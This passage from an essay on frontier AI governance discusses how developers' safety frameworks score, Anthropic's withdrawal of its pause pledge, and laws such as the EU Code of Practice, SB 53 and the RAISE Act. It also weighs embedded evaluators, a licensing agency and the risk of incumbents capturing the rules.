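A comparison among the companies is harder to dismiss. A company that matched the best existing practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in decision-making and oversight, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Appointing a risk officer or carrying out an internal audit requires no breakthrough in AI research, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

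Most frameworks leave the company free to decide whether to halt development. They use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like a pause, and do not make clear who has the final say or a veto. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Such a framework can help staff who want to be careful, but a company could continue development after almost any result and still claim to have followed it.

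Stelling and colleagues finished their work in December 2025. Two months later, Anthropic, the company they had scored highest, rewrote its policy and dropped its pause commitment. The change may matter more because of Anthropic's influence on other developers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If competitors were following Anthropic's example, they may also copy its exceptions.

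### Laws that leave the standard to the developer

A law could stop a company from withdrawing a criterion when it becomes inconvenient. So far, the main rules mostly require developers to have criteria but let them choose the criteria.

| Rule | Who sets the safety standard | What the rule itself requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, within the code's criteria for risk management | The developer gives its framework to the EU's AI Office |
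| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer publishes a framework and follows it |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer publishes a framework |
| White House Accord | The companies, as far as published accounts show | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary |

The European code goes furthest, specifying what a framework has to cover and requiring developers that sign it to say which risks they consider acceptable and why. Following the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, so a regulator can object to a framework that is too weak, but the developer still proposes the acceptable level of risk.

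California relies more on publicity. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. A $1 million fine is about a millionth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also unclear what would count as a violation.

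Punishing a company for breaking its own rules gives it a reason to write rules that are hard to break, such as a promise to "consider" a pause, which it can keep without pausing. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so changing the *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not automatically change what California can enforce. California's law does make it harder for a developer to weaken its commitments quietly, because a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version with a justification.

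New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic groups it with the Californian and European rules as laws that require developers to create and publish frameworks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is legally the weakest of the four because nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei considers its recommendations similar to the embedded evaluators he had called for earlier that month. An auditor could check whether a company follows its procedures, but would still need a standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

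Legislators had a good reason for this caution. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet describe in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be sufficient, and a legislature would probably do worse. Regulators can also learn from published frameworks. But a law of this kind adds little to a company's promises if the company can rewrite them.

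### People inside the company, and an agency outside it

Amodei wants every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, who would deal with part of the problem. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The complaints about Anthropic's delay show why this would be useful. Evaluators with ordinary staff access could have seen the November date in the company's plans, and in January they could see whether training had begun and what had improved. They could also check whether engineers were using a new model for forbidden research during its 14-day wait. Amodei hopes companies will agree on voluntary standards more easily when each can rely on evaluators to confirm that the others comply. Anthropic has begun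 working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to admit assessors from Apollo Research.

Finding enough trustworthy evaluators may be difficult. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discusses METR's "monopoly on trust" and a proposal for a kind of jury duty for AI researchers. An organization that evaluates every leading company and needs their cooperation to continue might hesitate to publish a damaging report.

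Evaluators also can't fix a weak criterion. If a company's framework states only that it may consider a pause, evaluators can confirm only that it considered one. Someone else has to write a stricter rule and enforce it.

A licensing agency with the power to block training, as Amodei proposes, would do both. 80,000 Hours gives the simplest argument for this, which is that each company now sets its own criteria, evaluates its own models and can change the criteria whenever it likes. Anthropic similarly writes, in the policy that dropped its pledge, that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties" who decide whether each company's argument for safety is adequate.

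An agency would also remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping the pledge, because the same rule would bind its competitors, at least within one country. An agency's tests would be as ambiguous as Anthropic's, but the law could adopt the old policy's default of treating a model as dangerous unless its developer can show otherwise.

OpenAI wants shared standards too, and accepts that interpreting them "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". But its proposal gives governments no specific role, as Diario TI notes, so companies that want to release their models would make those judgements.

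### Whether incumbents would write rules that exclude rivals

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office". He thinks that regulating laboratories that can afford many lawyers would let those laboratories write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

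There is some basis for concern that leading AI companies would shape the criteria in their own favour and that officials would abuse their power to enforce them. The companies that know most about frontier models would advise any agency, and they would naturally recommend tests they already pass and safeguards they have already built. If monitoring takes a fifth more computing power, a rich company can afford that more easily than a new one. An official who can block a training run can also use that power to favour a friend or punish a critic.

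The complaint about officials is exaggerated, since the administrative process Amodei wants is meant to prevent such abuses. A start-up that builds video tools on somebody else's model would probably never need a licence, because it would be far from the frontier. Licensing would be hardest on a company that has nearly caught up with the leaders, because it would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with them. But its model would be about as dangerous as theirs, so exempting the company because it is new would defeat the purpose of the rule.

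Chinese critics raise a similar objection about countries. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese officials have some reason to doubt that his proposed safety standard is neutral, even if it is reasonable.

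So far, leading companies seem more likely to weaken the rules than to make them too strict. Anthropic withdrew a promise because keeping it might have let competitors get ahead. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements for a similar reason. Companies that found their own criteria too burdensome would probably lobby an agency for criteria they could meet, and these might be easy for everyone.

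Some precautions would help against both kinds of influence. The agency could publish draft thresholds and invite smaller companies and independent researchers to challenge them before it knew how the next models would score. It could require a result, such as catching a certain share of planted misbehaviour, and let each developer decide how to achieve it, so that no incumbent could turn its own method into a legal requirement. Public money could fund the first evaluation of a new company's model. And if the agency had to give public reasons whenever it relaxed a limit, outsiders could more easily tell whether the evidence had changed or complying had just become more expensive.
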